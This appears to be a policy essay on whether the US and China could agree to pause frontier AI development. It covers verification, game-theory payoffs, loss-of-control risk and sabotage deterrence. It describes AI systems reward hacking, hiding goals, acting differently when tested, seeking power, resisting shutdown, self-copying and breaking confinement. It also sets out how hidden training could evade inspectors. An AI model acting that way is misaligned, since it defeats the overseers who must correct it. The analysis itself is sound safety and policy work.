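The best evidence that China would refuse comes from the Geneva talks of May 2024. Xi Jinping and his foreign minister had seemed serious about an emergency channel when they met the Americans in California six months earlier. But people who attended the Geneva talks told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the Chinese "naturally view" any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

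Sullivan helped run the export controls that the Chinese were complaining about, so he isn't a neutral witness. Still, his account fits Beijing's hostile response to Amodei in September 2026. It also suggests that the Chinese objected less to limits than to having them proposed by a country already restricting their chips.

Six months after Geneva, the two governments agreed in Peru to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan called this "a breaking of the seal" and urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but found it uninterested. That changed in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. In September Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In November, in Shenzhen, they agreed that people should always be involved in military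 decisions that use AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called that agreement one of the main achievements of the trip (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

China will therefore sign agreements about AI, but none of these requires it to slow down. They also lack detail. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the military agreement will work in practice. A pause would require China to give up far more than these agreements do, so its willingness to sign them is weak evidence that it would accept one.

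Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China is as indifferent to AGI as it claims. He says Mythos impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair", and that some fear they will never catch up. If he is right, a pause on equal terms should appeal to them. But Remler expects hard bargaining, and the Los Angeles Times describes a familiar pattern in which Beijing wins concessions by saying it is behind.

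The United States has not proposed a pause to China, so American officials can't know that China would refuse one. In May 2026 Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said that American policymakers had almost no interest in formal talks with China on AI governance because they saw a "winner-takes-all race".

### Whether China would cheat

China has kept some of its promises and broken others. The table lists six that resemble a pause in at least one respect.

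| Promise | What China did | How easily others could check |
|---|---|---|
| End nuclear tests (1996) | Has held no confirmed test since; American officials allege very small ones, which China denies | Easily for large tests, poorly for tiny ones |
| Give up chemical weapons (1997) | Admitted international inspectors hundreds of times; American officials doubt that its declarations were complete | Fairly easily at declared sites |
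| Follow international limits on missile exports (1992) | Supplied missile technology to Pakistan, which led to American sanctions | With difficulty, through spying |
| Obey a World Trade Organization (WTO) ruling against its limits on rare-earth exports (2014) | Dropped the quotas in 2015 | Easily |
| Stop stealing trade secrets by hacking (2015) | Intrusions fell, but by 2018 American officials said China was breaking the deal | With difficulty |
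| Buy an extra $200 billion of American exports (2020) | Bought less than 60% of the total it had promised | Easily |

China has a better record on promises that others can check, but the trade deal is an exception. Customs figures showed every month that China was falling short. The pandemic explains some of the shortfall, but China also had little to fear because the United States imposed no penalty. Monitoring deters a breach only if the other side responds to what it finds.

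The good cases are also weak evidence because those promises may have been easy to keep. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states mostly comply with treaties because most treaties ask for little more than states would have done anyway. China, for example, signed the test ban shortly after finishing a series of nuclear tests. A pause would be harder to keep, especially for leaders who thought AGI would bring permanent victory, because they would expect to gain more from cheating than from breaking any of the promises in the table.

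Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment describes the suspicion in Washington that China's emphasis on practical applications is "a fake out for an AGI program hidden in the mountains somewhere". The suspicion is hard to disprove, but such a program would still need chips.

### Whether Beijing could restrain its companies

The Chinese government can be ruthless and effective in controlling large companies. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before what would have been the largest stock market debut in history. The next year they told game companies to limit children to three hours of online play a week.

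The Chinese authorities have more trouble with small and scattered businesses. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas that destroys ozone, had been rising even though the world had agreed to end its production by 2010. Using air samples from South Korea and Japan, researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, where makers of insulating foam were using the gas illegally. Beijing apparently hadn't wanted the breach, but it took foreign scientists to find it. The government then cracked down, and emissions soon fell.

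Bitcoin mining, which uses warehouses of specialized computers, is a closer comparison. China banned it in 2021, but within months researchers at the University of Cambridge estimated that about a fifth of the world's mining was happening there. Many miners had probably disguised their location and never stopped. Training a frontier AI model is harder to hide because it usually requires thousands of chips working together, and only a few well-known companies can do it.

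It can be hard to tell whether a government or a company is cheating, as American accusations about distillation show. In April 2026 the White House accused Chinese actors of copying American models on an industrial scale, but did not say that Beijing approved. By September American agencies alleged that the Chinese government probably knew. Washington might face the same uncertainty if Chinese companies broke a pause. It would do better to agree with Beijing in advance that each government is responsible for its companies' violations, so that it could respond without first proving who ordered them.

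### Catching up within the rules

The claim that China would catch up lawfully is the most plausible of the four because it doesn't require China to act in bad faith. If both countries agreed to train nothing more capable than the best American model, American companies would stop at once, while Chinese companies, about seven months behind on average, could continue until they reached the limit. A pause of a year or two would probably end with the two countries level. Chinese factories could also keep improving their chips unless the agreement covered chips too.

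Several things would slow China down. Its companies would have no new American models to learn from, and they have less money. Sheehan compared OpenAI's value of nearly $800 billion in the spring of 2026 with about $20 billion for leading Chinese AI companies that had gone public. Chinese companies are also short of chips, and Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making them. Even so, China has ordered few of the H200, the best Nvidia chip it can buy under license, which Bessent attributes to its efforts to build its own chip industry. On November 16 the Commerce Department tightened the chip rules again, including on chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers.

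Bessent has an interest in saying that American controls work. But even if he is too optimistic, the United States would still have far more computing power than China at the end of a short pause.

The harm to the United States from losing its lead in models depends on whether an AGI advantage is believed to be decisive. Suppose the lead gives the United States a 70% chance of reaching AGI first and the pause reduces that to 50%. With the payoffs used earlier, the United States would lose 8 if second place were worth 60, less than the shared risk of 10 that a successful pause might remove. If second place were worth nothing, it would lose 20.

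Negotiators could reduce the loss by keeping the pause short or setting a lower limit for the country that is behind. Beijing would resent the second option because it would preserve the American lead.

### What the objection rules out

If the United States paused alone for longer than its lead, China could overtake it without breaking any promise, so the objection is strong against a long unilateral pause. Vance and Trump both had something like this in mind, since each described the United States holding back while China did not. The objection is weak against small unilateral steps such as Anthropic's six-week delay.

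The objection is much weaker against a pause that takes effect only if China joins. If China refuses, the United States never stops, so it loses only the time spent negotiating. If Chinese companies violate the pause, the United States can resume development, so cheating does damage only until the United States detects it and responds. Amodei, whose company would have to stop too, said in February 2026 that he was open to a slowdown on both sides if it could be verified.

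The gain from cheating depends on how fast a hidden program can work. Parrack's estimate that 3.5 times the compute makes research 1.9 times as fast implies that research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. A laboratory that secretly kept a tenth of its chips running would work at a bit less than a third of its normal speed. The table shows how many months of ordinary progress it would make before the United States resumed work.

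| Chips in the hidden program | US resumes after 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the laboratory's chips | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| One tenth | 1.9 | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| One hundredth | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

With a seven-month lead, the United States would have nearly two years to find and respond to a program that used a tenth of a laboratory's chips. A program using all of them would catch up in seven months, but it would be much easier to find.

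This margin for error exists only while America is ahead. If China had caught up during the pause without violating it, any month of progress in the table would put China ahead. The square-root rule is rough and would fail if AI began to improve itself quickly. In the RAND model, the gain from cheating likewise depends on the chance that AGI arrives before the other side can respond.

### Seeing a breach before it pays

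The Soviet Union broke two arms treaties during the Cold War, and the United States could detect one violation but not the other because a radar is easier to see than a germ-weapons laboratory. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in breach of the ABM Treaty. The Soviet government eventually admitted the violation and dismantled the radar. But its germ-weapons program, which violated the Biological Weapons Convention, employed tens of thousands of people for well over a decade before a defector revealed its scale in 1989. The convention had no inspections, and the laboratories looked like ordinary research institutes.

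A frontier data center is more like the radar. Inspectors could check for breaches in three main ways:

- **Chip counts.** Only a few factories make advanced chips, so inspectors could compare the number produced and sold with the number they find.
- **Data-center inspections.** Inspectors could visit sites, look at how the chips are connected and check records of what they have been running.
- **Power use.** Large data centers need a great deal of electricity and cooling, which satellites and grid records can reveal even at undeclared sites.

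These methods work better against large programs than small ones. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second for typical training and achieves perhaps 40% of that in practice. A thousand of them would reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose in about a month. They would use about 1.4 megawatts, roughly as much as a thousand American homes, and a factory could easily hide that load. A cluster of 100,000 chips would use about 140 megawatts and would be very hard to disguise.

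Inspectors would have to detect the smaller program by counting chips, but China has already acquired chips that nobody has counted. The servers in the Supermicro smuggling case were worth $2.5 billion, enough to buy about 80,000 H100s at 2025 prices, or eighty times as many chips as the smaller program needs. Inspectors would have to estimate this hidden stock before they could call their count complete.

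A country could also hide prohibited training among permitted uses of chips. Companies would still use chips to run existing models during a pause, and they could use some of those chips to train new ones. Inspectors would therefore need to know what the chips were doing as well as how many there were. Companies could keep logs of the work and let inspectors rerun random samples, but inspectors would then need access to code and data that neither side wants to share.

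Better algorithms are the hardest problem for verification. As efficiency improved, inspectors would have to look for ever smaller programs, which makes a long pause harder to verify than a short one. Satellites cannot detect new algorithms, so governments would have to rely on spies, defectors and employees willing to report their bosses, and an agreement would need to protect people who speak up. The chance of a breakthrough in a small hidden laboratory never falls to zero.

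### Whether Beijing could trust Washington

China would have to ask the same questions about the United States. It has more to fear from cheating, because the United States has about nine times as much compute. If inspectors missed a tenth of the chips in each country, the missed chips in the United States would have almost as much computing power as all the chips in China.

Elections make American promises harder to believe. In 2018 Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran, although international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was complying. A treaty would bind the United States more firmly, but it needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999. A two-year pause that began after January 2027 would outlast Trump's term, and his successor could end it.

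A pause would also be hard to enforce on American companies. Chinese regulators can call in the heads of a few companies, but an American president would probably need a law to stop private firms from training models. Garekar (2026) reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Congress was divided and inactive on AI regulation in September 2026, and that significant legislation looked unlikely before a major incident. Democrats will control Congress from January, but Trump has said he won't hesitate to use his veto.

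On November 19, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) reports. But the next day he said that he and Xi had agreed to do "some joint guardrails", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026), though he gave no specifics. His administration had tightened its chip controls days before the meeting, and Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Washington would sign an agreement on AI and keep trying to win the AI race.

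Inspections would also test whether the United States was sincere. When Congress implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention, it allowed the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. A similar exemption for data centers would let the United States keep inspectors out of the buildings China most wanted to see, and China would surely demand the same right.

Each country could protect itself by resuming work if it saw the other cheating. This would protect China less, because it would resume with about a ninth of the other country's computing power.

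## When losing control threatens both countries

Governments that worry about a rival cheating on a pause usually assume that the winner of the race would control what it built. If they are wrong, a superintelligence would endanger the country that built it as much as that country's enemies, and winning the race would not be worth it. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, contrasts this with ordinary weapons. A missile does its main damage to the country it hits, and its owner has to fear only retaliation. The physicists of the Manhattan Project considered whether the bomb might destroy everybody by igniting the atmosphere. They understood the bomb well enough to rule that out, but nobody understands superintelligence that well.

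In a two-country model from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, losing control can be worse for a country than winning is good. If the expected harm is large enough, each country is better off with a moratorium, even if its leaders care about nobody else. The researchers don't claim that governments already see the harm as that large.

### How a builder could lose control

Companies train AI systems partly by rewarding behavior they want. Rendall and colleagues describe two ways this can fail. First, the reward may poorly reflect what the trainers want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to collect it. Second, trainers can see what a system does but mostly not why, so a system that behaves well in training may have a goal that makes it behave differently later. Testing can't rule this out, because the most advanced models can often tell when they are being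 tested and sometimes adjust what they do.

A superintelligence with the wrong goal could harm people without being hostile to them, for instance by using resources they need. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more power and with nobody able to switch the system off, so it would have a reason to seek power and resist correction. It might copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it running. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents broke rules meant to confine them, though their developers could still shut them down.

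### Why a bigger prize means a bigger danger

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who believes in a decisive advantage should expect a loss of control to be both worse and more likely, though they take no position on how likely it is. It would be worse because an AI that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. It would be more likely because such an AI would have to be far ahead of every other AI, which suggests that it had improved extremely fast. Methods that controlled its predecessors might fail on it, and engineers would have had little time to find new ones, with even less if they were racing.

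The argument is strongest for an AI that acts on its own. Software that found submarines by combining sensor readings might undermine nuclear deterrence without being able to take over anything. A strategist who expects that kind of advantage can believe that the advantage would be large and the risk of losing control small, but must then explain how one narrow tool would be decisive.

Katzke and Futerman add that even an obedient superintelligence could ruin the country that built it. Whoever controlled it, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over China, which would make a coup much easier. Winning would then be worth less to most citizens than A suggests. It might still be worth a great deal to the few who expected to be in charge, some of whom may be deciding whether to race.

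Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five kinds of catastrophe: a takeover by an AI with the wrong goals, misuse by whoever controls AGI, a preventive war, a series of smaller disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that each do as they are told. Learning to control AI would prevent the takeover but not necessarily the others. If the five were independent and each had a 5% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 23%.

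They also point out that the risk of losing control reduces the expected benefit of racing. A decisive advantage requires some person or government to stay in control of the AI, but the very rapid self-improvement that is supposed to create the advantage also makes control harder to keep. Racing also weakens safety research. If it doubles the speed of progress, engineers have half as long with each generation of models to learn how to make the next one safe. Safety tests are also of little use if a country is unwilling to stop when they reveal a danger.

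Rendall and colleagues emphasize instead that no country gains if its rival loses control. Each therefore has a reason to share what it learns about safety. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. But Rendall and colleagues also warn that the least cautious developer might decide the outcome. They cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. An agreement between the United States and China would not bind developers in other countries, although few of them could afford the computing power that frontier models need today.

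Leonard Dung is an author of both papers and of the KU Leuven model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among researchers working separately.

### What it does to the cost of holding back

The RAND model counts loss of control in the shared risk, c, but leaves the prize unchanged. Abraham and colleagues suggest linking the two as an extension but don't work it out. The example in which second place is worth nothing shows the effect of linking them. In that example A is 100 and the lone racer has a 70% chance of coming first, so it expects 70. A country expects 50 if neither races, and the difference of 20 is the first-mover term.

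Let z be the chance that a hurried AGI escapes control, and V the value a country puts on that outcome. Suppose for now that an ordinary pace carries no such chance, and ignore the other harms in c. If the rival holds back, racing is worth 70(1 − z) + zV and holding back is worth 50. Racing therefore pays only if

20(1 − z) > z(50 − V).

The left side is the first-mover term, reduced because only a fraction 1 − z of the first-mover gap remains. The right side is the shared risk that, with probability z, each country gets V instead of the 50 it could otherwise have expected. A higher z therefore weakens the case for racing by lowering the left side and raising the right.

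| Value of losing control (V) | Racing dominates if z is below |
|---|---|
| 50, as good as an even chance of winning or losing | 100% |
| 25 | 44% |
| 0, as bad as losing the race | 29% |
| −100 | 12% |
| −1,000 | 2% |

A government that thought losing control was as bad as losing to China would keep racing unless the chance of losing control were above 29%, while one that thought losing control was much worse would stop at a few percent. Two governments could therefore agree completely about the technology and still choose differently.

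A higher z also reduces a country's loss from holding back alone, which is 20(1 − z), or 16 if z is 20%. The loss from the short pause in the original example would fall from 2 to 1.6. The reduction is modest, and racing is still the better reply to a rival that races.

Katzke and Futerman call the result a trust dilemma, another name for the coordination game. They illustrate it with payoffs of 10 each if both countries hold back, 1 each if both race, 2 for a country that races alone and 0 for one that holds back alone. With those payoffs, a country should hold back if it is more than about 11% sure that its rival will. They conclude that verification could be good enough even if it is far from perfect. In the extended RAND example, with z at 20%, a country needs to be 53% sure that its rival will hold back if V is −100, but only 8% sure if V is −1,000.

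The payoffs in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less favorable. They start from a prisoner's dilemma and change it in three steps. They lower the value of a mutual race because of its dangers, then lower the value of racing alone because it may not bring a decisive advantage, and finally raise the value of mutual restraint because cooperation makes everyone safer. After the second step, they say racing no longer dominates, but a country still never does worse by racing than by holding back. Restraint becomes attractive only after the third step, when a country needs to be just over a third sure that its rival will also hold back. They warn against putting much weight on their numbers, but the steps show how much their case relies on the added benefit of cooperation.

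Mutual restraint is harder to sustain if a slower pace is dangerous too. Suppose V is 0 and an ordinary pace carries a 20% chance of losing control. The chance at racing speed would then have to exceed 43%, instead of 29%, for mutual restraint to be stable. If nobody could control AGI at any speed, slowing down would only delay the loss of control. To avoid it, the countries would have to agree not to build AGI, an option the RAND model leaves out because it assumes that AGI always arrives.

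### When only one government is worried

Another extension lets the two countries disagree about the risk. If the first-mover term stays at 20 but Washington puts c at 30 and Beijing puts it at 10, Washington prefers mutual restraint, which is worth 50 to it, to racing alone, which is worth 40. Beijing expects 60 from racing alone and 50 from mutual restraint, so it races. Washington then expects 0 if it holds back and 20 if it races, so it races too.

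If Washington had also put c at 10, both countries would still have raced. Persuading American leaders that the danger is three times as large only makes them expect a worse outcome from the race. The roles could also be reversed, with a worried Beijing racing because Washington is not worried.

If Beijing came to share Washington's estimate of 30, mutual restraint would become stable, but each country would still need to be two-thirds sure that the other would hold back. Evidence that persuades both governments is therefore far more useful than evidence that persuades only one. Rendall and colleagues recommend bringing Chinese experts into international forums on AI safety, which might help persuade both. A warning from an American government that also wants to keep China behind will probably sound like a tactic, as Amodei's did in September.

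### When each racer adds to the danger

In a further extension of the RAND model, two racers are more dangerous than one. In the simplest version, each racer contributes half the risk. A country that races then gains 20 and adds c/2 to its own expected harm, whatever its rival does. Holding back is therefore rational, even if the rival races, when c is more than 40.

| Risk if both race (c) | One racer causes all of it | Each racer adds half |
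|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | Both race | Both race |
| 20 to 40 | Both hold back if they trust each other enough | Both race |
| Above 40 | Both hold back if they trust each other enough | Both hold back, with no need for trust |

If c is 50, a country whose rival races expects 5 from holding back and 0 from racing. Neither is attractive, but a rational government would hold back. It would do so even if its rival thought the danger was small, so persuading one government of the danger could now make a difference.

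Splitting the risk also has a drawback when c is between 20 and 40. It turns a situation where trust could produce restraint into a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that races alone now causes only half the harm. If c is 30, racing alone is worth 55 and mutual restraint is worth 50, so each country would cheat. Advocates of a unilateral pause can use this version of the model only if they think the danger is very large.

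Which version is closer to reality depends on how an AI would escape. If each country's AI had an independent 30% chance of escaping, a second racer would raise the chance of disaster from 30% to 51%. If one country were certain to lose control, the other would add no risk by racing. The country in the lead may also account for more than half of the risk, since it will probably build the dangerous system first and its rival learns from its models. That would give the United States a better reason than China to hold back alone.

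### "Better dead than Red"

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that some officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. In a passage from their *Superintelligence Strategy* that Rendall and colleagues quote, they compare this reasoning to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that defeat was worse than risking nuclear war.

The physicist Arthur Compton thought it better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity with an atomic test that might ignite the atmosphere. A conquered people can sometimes regain its freedom, as France did in 1944, but extinction is permanent. A believer in permanent domination would reply that a superintelligence could prevent such a recovery.

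Katzke and Futerman show why an ordinary, security-minded government might build superintelligence despite knowing the danger. Suppose American leaders think there is a 10% chance they will lose control if they build it, and a 20% chance that, if they don't, China will build it and either dominate them or lose control itself. If they consider all these outcomes equally bad, they will build it because the risk is lower.

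The choice is sensitive to how much worse extinction is than subjection. If China would certainly keep control of its AI, American leaders should refuse to build once they consider extinction more than twice as bad as subjection. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set this comparison aside, although they note that it might strengthen their case. In the extended RAND example, a government that preferred extinction to defeat would set V above 0. With V at 25, it would race unless the chance of losing control exceeded 44%, and with V at 50, it would race at any chance short of certainty.

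"Better dead than Red" is an argument against holding back alone, and it is much weaker against an agreement that both countries keep, because neither death nor subjection follows if nobody builds a superintelligence. A leader who sincerely believes the slogan should still prefer that agreement to a race, provided inspectors can check it. But he would demand more reliable inspections than Compton would have, because he considers being cheated a worse outcome than Compton did.

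### Leaders who expect to keep control

Many leaders may think that engineers will solve the control problem. If z is close to zero, the first-mover term stays near 20 and c falls to whatever the other dangers contribute. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report, and partly accept, an argument that racing may also help to solve the problem, because researchers learn more from studying powerful systems than weak ones and powerful systems could do some of the research themselves. OpenAI planned to build an automated researcher for this purpose but disbanded the team responsible in 2024.

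Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that preventing the other catastrophes depends on laws, treaties and institutions, which take time to change however good the AI is. This is persuasive about preventive war and misuse but less so about control itself, where both sides are guessing because nobody can test a method on systems that don't exist yet. Rendall and colleagues worry that an AI that had behaved well for years would make governments complacent, as decades without a nuclear war have done.

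A belief that only the rival would lose control is harder to answer, because it turns the danger into a reason to race. Suppose Washington is sure it can control AGI but thinks China would have a 30% chance of losing control, and values that disaster at −100. Coming second is then worth −30 instead of 0. The first-mover gap grows from 100 to 130 and the first-mover term from 20 to 26, while Washington sees no added risk in its own haste. If Chinese leaders believe the same about the United States, each country races harder because it fears the other will lose control.

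A government with this belief could also try to make its rival more careful. If American engineers know how to control AGI, publishing their methods would bring the value of second place back towards 0. Washington might hesitate, since techniques that make an AI obedient also make it more useful to an army. But a race would give a supposedly careless rival less time to be careful, so a government that sincerely fears Chinese accidents should not want China to hurry.

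### What researchers think the odds are

AI researchers disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. In a large 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the median estimate of the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. The 10% figure came from a question that specifically named people's inability to control AI. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, yet about two-thirds thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

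Rendall and colleagues also cite the same survey's finding that 40% of respondents saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. Such a system wouldn't necessarily lead to a loss of control, since people might notice it and stop it. The survey is also three years old, and people who are good at building AI aren't necessarily good at forecasting its effects.

Opinions outside the survey include both extremes. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares named their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Fearon doubts that anyone can say much about a machine whose powers by definition exceed what people can imagine. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. Some philosophers hope that a sufficiently intelligent AI would discover what is morally right and act on it, though it might know what is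 right and not care. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and concluded that it did not justify extreme confidence either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it does not.

The KU Leuven essay cites 2023 polls in which 61% of Americans said that AI poses risks to humanity and 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that it could cause extinction. The polls don't estimate how likely these outcomes are.

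At the survey's median probabilities, the choice between racing and restraint depends on how bad a country thinks losing control would be. At 10%, racing still dominates in the extended example if losing control is worth −100 to a country, but not if it is worth −1,000. The comparison is rough because the survey asked about the overall chance of disaster, while the model needs the increase caused by racing. A government that thought racing would raise the chance from 9% to 10% would have much less reason to slow down than one that thought it would raise it from 1% to 10%. Governments cannot learn from the survey figures which of these cases they face.

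## Sabotage and preventive attack as a check on the leader

A race can also end without a winner because the country that is behind attacks first. If its leaders expect to lose everything once their rival builds superintelligence, they have a reason to wreck the project before it succeeds. If both countries know this, neither can safely try to pull ahead, even if it is sure it could control what it built.

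### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) turned this idea into a theory of deterrence, or discouraging an action by threatening to punish it or make it fail. The theory is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would destroy it in return. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data.

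Under MAIM, states threaten any rival that tries to gain a "strategic monopoly", which is roughly a decisive strategic advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about a project in which AI systems do all the AI research. Even if this made research only ten times faster, they note, a decade of progress would take a year. Rivals would have reason to fear such a project whether or not the builder kept control of it, because a builder in control could dominate everybody else and a loss of control would endanger everybody.

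The threatened responses escalate from spying and covert interference to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They also think MAIM already describes the relationship between the leading AI powers, because the largest AI projects depend on huge data centers that are hard to protect. Building them underground would take three to five times as long and could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and rivals could interfere during construction. A government that expected its project to fail would have little reason to start, so a stalemate could delay superintelligence without a treaty.

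TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* says that the United States might threaten sabotage if China were about to build a self-improving superintelligence, and that China or Russia might do the same to the United States. Russia may have the strongest motive, since it has little chance of building one first.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the stalemate to last on its own. Governments would agree not to fortify their data centers, just as the superpowers kept themselves vulnerable to each other through the ABM Treaty. They would also put the data centers far from cities, tell each other how they would respond to particular actions, and accept inspections so that nobody attacked a data center that was only running chatbots.

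MAIM's supporters present it as more realistic than a pause. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that armies want the abilities a moratorium would forbid, and that countries will break a treaty with no threat of force behind it. But the same threat could enforce a pause. In 2023 Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

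### Why it differs from nuclear deterrence

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney identify seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence effective and argue that AI meets none of them reliably.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| There is a clear trigger | A launch | Some point in a gradual advance |
| The other side can see it | Yes, in time to respond | Perhaps not, and the AI's abilities are hard to judge from outside |
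| It knows whom to blame | Yes | Often not, if an attack is covert or an AI carries it out |
| Its means of response survive | Very likely | Unclear |
| The response works | Very likely | Unclear, since a project can move or rebuild |
| The weapon stays under control | Very likely | Unclear |
| Both sides understand the arrangement | Yes | Not yet |

The most important difference between MAD and MAIM may be what triggers an attack. Under MAD, a country may own thousands of warheads as long as it doesn't launch them, whereas under MAIM, building the technology is itself the offense. Companies in both countries do some of that work every day, and most people think it is legitimate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that governments would have to treat a large training run as something like an act of war.

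The threat of sabotage may also be less durable than the threat of nuclear retaliation. A missile submarine can wait at sea for months and still fire back after its country has been ruined. A country that threatens sabotage may have to act before its rival's AI is good enough to block the attack, so its threat weakens as the project nears completion.

The two threats also differ in what a country risks by carrying them out. A country that retaliates after a nuclear attack has already lost its cities, while one that sabotages a data center risks cities it still has. According to Wildeford and Delaney, the Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might decide they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war, and American leaders who expected this would ignore the threat of sabotage.

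### Unclear red lines and uncertain sabotage

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft treaty described earlier, also focuses on the trigger. A red line works only if nobody can do the forbidden thing without crossing it, others can see when it is crossed, and everybody knows where it is. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He expects such an effort to take months, long enough for rivals to notice and disrupt it.

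Abecassis replies that it might go faster than that, and a line drawn there leaves almost no margin for error. Companies are already automating their research a little at a time, so no single step would clearly justify an attack. Offering inspections doesn't solve the problem, because states are supposed to get inspections by threatening sabotage but need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

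He also doubts that sabotage would stop a project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached, and an AI company can restore an earlier copy of a damaged model. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both projects but didn't stop them, though he admits that the sample is limited. If sabotage only delays a project, it may not deter a government that expects to rule the world once the project succeeds. The attacker would then have to threaten something else the leader values, which would bring the two countries closer to war.

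His solution is to draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers, which outsiders can monitor. That would turn MAIM into a pause backed by force and delay many of AI's benefits.

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary, made several of these criticisms first, and Wildeford and Delaney credit it for some of theirs. Mazarr repeated its main points in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that the threat isn't credible, that there is no clear threshold, and that intelligence about a rival's AI would be too unreliable to act on. Together, these problems could make MAIM dangerous as well as ineffective, because a government that misread a rival's progress might attack a project that posed no threat. Mazarr thinks the move to superintelligence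 will take many steps over a long period and bring more power in some areas than in others. If he is right, no single moment would justify an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that states will want to sabotage a threatening project whether or not anybody adopts MAIM as policy, and that the right measures could turn this impulse into stable deterrence. MAIM's defenders answer the objection that China is only months behind by arguing that a few months could become a very large gap in ability once AI does the research. A defender commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's article adds that stealing a model's weights is a kind of sabotage, since it shrinks the gap. This is a good point, and theft would also be less likely than a missile to start a war.

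Red lines may also not need to be as clear as the critics require. Writing later for IAPS, Delaney observes that Russia doesn't know exactly which intrusion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, yet the uncertainty still restrains it. An attacker that started with minor sabotage would show what it would not tolerate and leave time to negotiate. However, nobody has experience with superintelligence, whereas air forces have dealt with intrusions for decades.

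### A threat only a believer can make

The RAND model from earlier can show when a threat of sabotage is credible. Suppose a country is certain to reach AGI second unless it sabotages the leader, and that successful sabotage restores an even chance of coming first. Its expected payoff rises from B to 0.5A + 0.5B, an increase of half the first-mover gap. If sabotage works with probability s and costs the attacker K, including the risk of retaliation, it pays only if

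s × 0.5(A − B) > K.

Let A be 100 and s be one half. The left side is then 10 if second place is worth 60, and 25 if second place is worth nothing. A sabotage campaign that costs 15 would therefore make sense to a government that thinks second place is worth nothing, but not to one that thinks it is worth 60. Covert interference that costs 5 would make sense to both, so minor sabotage is weak evidence that a government holds the belief.

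Physical attacks require a much stronger belief that an AGI advantage would be decisive. Suppose a missile strike had a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war that the attacker valued at −1,000. The expected loss would be about 50, and the strike would be worthwhile only if coming second were worth less than −100. Being conquered might be that bad, but losing market share would not. A country that expects to catch up within a year has no reason to take such a risk, so American leaders would have little reason to believe its threat to attack.

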